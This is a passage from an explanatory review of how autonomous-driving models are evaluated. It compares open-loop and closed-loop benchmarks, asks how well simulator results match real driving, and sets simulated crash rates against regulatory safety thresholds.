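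The correlation of 0.90 is based on only eight methods, and its approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest methods, which are last in both rankings. Among the five methods with the highest PDM scores, the correlation is 0.60. Wang and colleagues found that repeated Bench2Drive tests of one model vary by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. The study therefore supports using the PDM score to separate methods of very different quality, but not to choose between methods with similar scores.

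For the collision part alone, the correlation is 0.45, but this is only weak evidence that safety on NAVSIM is a poor predictor of closed-loop driving. The correlation rises to 0.68 without SafeDrive, which has the best collision score and comes fifth on Bench2Drive. The collision scores also span only 1.7 points, so tiny differences decide the order. Wang and colleagues compared them with Bench2Drive's driving score, which includes progress and traffic rules, so their result doesn't show whether models with few collisions on NAVSIM also have few in closed loop.

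The two studies disagree partly because they test different things. Developers usually train a separate version of their method for Bench2Drive, since its images come from CARLA. Wang and colleagues therefore measured whether a good design does well on both benchmarks when it is trained separately for each. Gao and colleagues ran released models unchanged, including four that had never trained in AlpaSim. Their test is closer to what happens when a car meets unfamiliar conditions.

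Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tried to improve the prediction without running a full closed-loop test. Their method, which became the second version of NAVSIM, first scores a four-second plan made from real images. It then scores plans made from images rendered in advance at other positions the car might have reached, up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's position. If $s_1$ is the first score, $s_i$ the score from rendered position $x_i$, and $\hat x$ the point where the first plan ended, the combined score is

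$$s = s_1 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The positions nearest to where the model was heading count most, so a model whose plan drifts left is tested mainly on whether it can recover from the left.

Cao and colleagues compared this score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners that receive true positions. The Pearson correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 when scoring a single plan. If the scores follow a bell curve, the method puts about 85% of randomly chosen pairs of planners in the same order as nuPlan's score, and scoring a single plan does so for about 81%. The share would be lower among strong competitors, because the 83 planners include very simple ones, such as programs that just hold the car's current motion.

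### Small errors that only closed-loop tests reveal

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built Lao Siji, tested whether models can turn at junctions. It took 269 turns from AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey and judged each one separately. On NAVSIM's turning scenes, the plans of four released models succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same models passed only 9% to 68% of turns, even though the rule was more lenient.

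An open-loop test always starts from a position that a human driver reached, and models plan well from there. In AlpaSim's junctions, the py123d_garage plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when the car was on the recorded path, and in 12% when the model drove by itself.

Small errors in the car's heading can make a model fail a turn. Turning the car 4 degrees one way at the junction entrance made py123d_garage fail 3 of 17 turns that it had passed before, and WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44. Turning it 4 degrees the other way caused no failures in either model. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error let py123d_garage pass 7 of 10 turns that it had failed, while a correction of the same size in a random direction fixed none.

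The length of the drive affects the ranking. In the original *NAVSIM* experiments, the PDM score agreed better with closed-loop results when the closed-loop drive lasted 4 seconds instead of 15. Early mistakes also matter more in long drives. On Odyssey, the released models never reached 16% to 40% of the turns, usually because the drive had already ended.

Even AlpaSim's two competition tracks can rank the same models differently. *Argus* reports that DrivoR beat KE:SAI's TransFuser-K1 by 91.0 to 90.3 on the nuPlan track, which has short scenes, but lost by 50.4 to 78.4 on the other track, which has longer ones. Scene length could explain the reversal, but so could the recordings, which come from different cars and cities on the two tracks.

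### Home advantage

Models tend to do best in the simulator their developers worked with. Five models in the turn study had been developed with one of its three benchmarks. On average, they passed 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two. WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns on HUGSIM and 9% on AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's model, passed 66% on AlpaSim and 42% on HUGSIM.

The seven models rank in almost opposite orders on AlpaSim and HUGSIM when ranked by turns passed, with a rank correlation of about −0.76. The HUGSIM order is uncertain because the pass rates are all between 42% and 68%, each with an interval of roughly ±15 points. AlpaSim separates the models more clearly. The three models developed on it passed 54% to 76% of turns, while the others passed at most 19%.

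KE:SAI points out that existing open driving models often need separately tuned weights for each benchmark. It evaluates py123d_garage on six benchmarks with one set of weights. Using the same weights on every benchmark doesn't remove the home advantage, but it prevents developers from presenting several specialised models as one general model.

### Why the simulators disagree

Simulators differ in whether they mostly test steering or reactions to traffic. AlpaSim lets a car stray up to 4 metres from its route, which is little more than the width of a lane. In Gao and colleagues' tests, UniAD left the road or the corridor around its route in 236 of 433 scenes and had an at-fault front collision in 65. For DrivoR the figures were 140 and 55. For py123d_garage and Lao Siji, which trained in AlpaSim, the two kinds of failure were about equally common. AlpaSim's ranking of the other models therefore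 largely reflects how well they keep to the route in unfamiliar images.

HUGSIM adds vehicles to the recorded scene in 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers to hit the car being tested. A replay of the recorded human drive, which doesn't react to the added vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. Failing a turn lowers the score much less. WA-JEPA and py123d_garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA passes 68% of its turns and py123d_garage passes 51%.

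Replayed traffic can also give a good driving policy a low score. *Argus* trains a policy in simulated traffic where copies of the policy control every road user. The policy drives from simplified drawings of camera views. On HUGSIM it scored 75.7 out of 100, compared with 51.3 for the best camera model. On AlpaSim's longer track it scored 61.1, compared with 78.4 for the best camera model. The researchers attribute the AlpaSim result to rear impacts from replayed cars, which penalise cautious braking, and to highway speeds that the policy had never practised.

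The policy was then trained further, mostly in traffic that replays recordings. This was less than 1% of its total training, but it raised the AlpaSim score to 89.3 and lowered the HUGSIM score to 71.2. The recordings included AlpaSim's own training scenes, so part of the gain probably came from familiarity with them. Even so, the policy went from trailing by 17 points to leading by 11.

Replay can work against fast drivers too. In 31 of the 35 front collisions whose timing Gao and colleagues knew, Lao Siji was ahead of the recorded human, typically by 2 seconds. Replayed cars can't brake for a car that arrives early, as real drivers might have. Wang and colleagues argue that replay also favours caution in NAVSIM's four-second test, because a car that avoids every other vehicle scores well and the test ends before it blocks anyone.

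Penalties for slow driving widen that difference. Wang and colleagues describe a car that drives slightly too slowly and loses about 2% on NAVSIM. On a longer route, the same car might miss a green light, wait through the red, collect penalties and run out of time. They offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it. It would mainly affect the ranking of cautious models, and only when the score includes speed.

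Simulators also simplify the car. Sagmeister and colleagues ran more than 550 simulations of an autonomous race car and compared them with one real lap at Monza, at speeds up to 267 km/h. Their detailed vehicle model predicted the real car's largest sideways deviation from its path to within about 0.1 metres. Models with simpler tyres or only one track of wheels were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, or more than 40%, and mostly predicted that the car would stay closer to its path than it did. The researchers had tuned the detailed model to data from the real car, which helps explain its accuracy.

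Most of these simplifications matter less in ordinary driving. Ignoring the delay before the steering and brakes respond is an exception, because the effect of doing so didn't shrink at lower accelerations. If one model brakes early and another relies on hard braking at the last moment, a simulator without this delay would make the second look safer than it is.

### Does simulated driving match real driving?

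In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded real drives by one driving model, rebuilt the scenes in NVIDIA's simulator and ran the same model there. This gave them 138 pairs of real and simulated drives at intersections and 75 on curved roads. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. For both measures, the correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9.

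The aim was to reduce the number of real drives needed. Suppose $\bar F$ is the average over $n$ real drives, $\bar G$ the simulated average for the same drives, and $\bar G'$ the average over $k$ extra simulated drives. Their estimate of real performance is

$$\hat\mu = \bar F - \beta\,(\bar G - \bar G')$$

where $\beta$ is a factor calculated from the pairs. If the real drives happened to be easier than usual, the simulator shows this, and the formula corrects for it. With the best $\beta$, the variance falls by the share $\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is here the ordinary correlation between real and simulated values. For distances at intersections, the 138 real drives and 781 extra simulated ones gave the precision of 807 real drives.

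Such agreement is not automatic. In the same study, a walking robot's errors in simulation and reality had a correlation of only 0.07.

Even a correlation near 1 for a single model doesn't show that a simulator ranks models correctly. It shows that the simulator knows which scenes are hard for that model. If the simulator adds an average error $b_A$ to model A's failure rate and $b_B$ to model B's, then

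$$\text{simulated gap} = \text{real gap} + (b_A - b_B)$$

Suppose A fails in 10% of runs on the road and B in 7%, but B performs poorly on rendered images, so the simulator adds 2 points to A's rate and 8 to B's. The simulated rates are then 12% and 15%, which makes A look safer although B is. Only real drives by both models can reveal this. With those drives, Luo and colleagues' formula would correct each model's estimate separately.

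*DREAM* (2026) tested three control models for a robot arm on two tasks, both in reality and in a simulated reconstruction of the scene. The simulator ranked the models correctly on both tasks, although its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Three models have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match the real one on a given task one time in six. The result is encouraging but may not carry over to driving, which involves other drivers.

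There is less evidence from real cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) tested policies in a closed-loop simulator and in a driver-assistance system on real roads, where they could keep a lane and change lanes. A human supervises such a system, so these tests don't show how often the policies would crash without supervision.

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested two cars on a test track. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten of its tests, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Ten passes rule out only failure rates above about 26%. A Lincoln running Autoware.Universe drove on the track among virtual vehicles and crashed in several of the ways the researchers had seen in simulation. They gave Autoware the virtual vehicles' true positions, so the test didn't cover its ability to detect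 them. The two cars' results can't be compared because the tests were different.

None of these studies measures the crash rates of several driving models both in a simulator and on the road, so the evidence that a simulated safety ranking would hold on real streets is indirect. *Argus*, whose model leads most of the tests in the paper, lists evaluation on images from cars in use as an open task.

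### Safer than a rival, or safe enough?

Even a ranking that held on every road would only show which models are safer than others, and the safest could still crash far more often than human drivers. From about 3,500 simulated laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. That is roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan, who crash about 3 times per million miles. A model that crashed half as often as Autoware would rank above it but still crash about 500 times as often as those drivers.

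The simulated human drivers behind this estimate crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real-world rate. That supports the traffic model, but not the simulation of Autoware, which received true positions here too.

Regulators set absolute thresholds, so a model can't meet them just by outranking another company's model. China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to TechNode, it covers passenger and freight vehicles with Level 3 systems, which may need a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't within their intended conditions. *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (车市新探, 2026), a Chinese motoring column, reports that a system must drive at least as well as a qualified and attentive human driver and must not create unreasonable risks to its users or others. Manufacturers have to submit a safety case, a structured file of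 hazards, tests and responses to faults, which inspectors check alongside confirmation tests.

The UN's older Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a similar standard, a "competent and careful human driver". Its newer rules for automated driving systems in general, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and Regulation No. 185, are still changing. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the legislation, reports that China, the United States, the European Union and four other governments proposed further amendments in November 2026, with final drafts due by January 2029. It also describes a Chinese industry plan with a higher goal, that automated vehicles should be substantially safer than human drivers by 2030.

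An attentive driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, because crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If attentive drivers crashed half as often as average, a system that matched the average would crash twice as often as an attentive driver.

A relative result can help with an absolute question if one of the models already has a record on the road. Suppose model A has crashed twice per million miles, and a new model B fails half as often in simulation. If the ratio carries over, B's rate would be about one crash per million miles:

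$$r_B^{\text{road}} \approx r_A^{\text{road}} \times \frac{r_B^{\text{sim}}}{r_A^{\text{sim}}}$$

The formula works only if the ratio of the models' failure rates, and not just their ranking, is the same in simulation as on the road. In a suite of hazards, that ratio depends on how the designers weighted the scenarios. No published comparison has yet tested the ratio against the crash records of two driving models.
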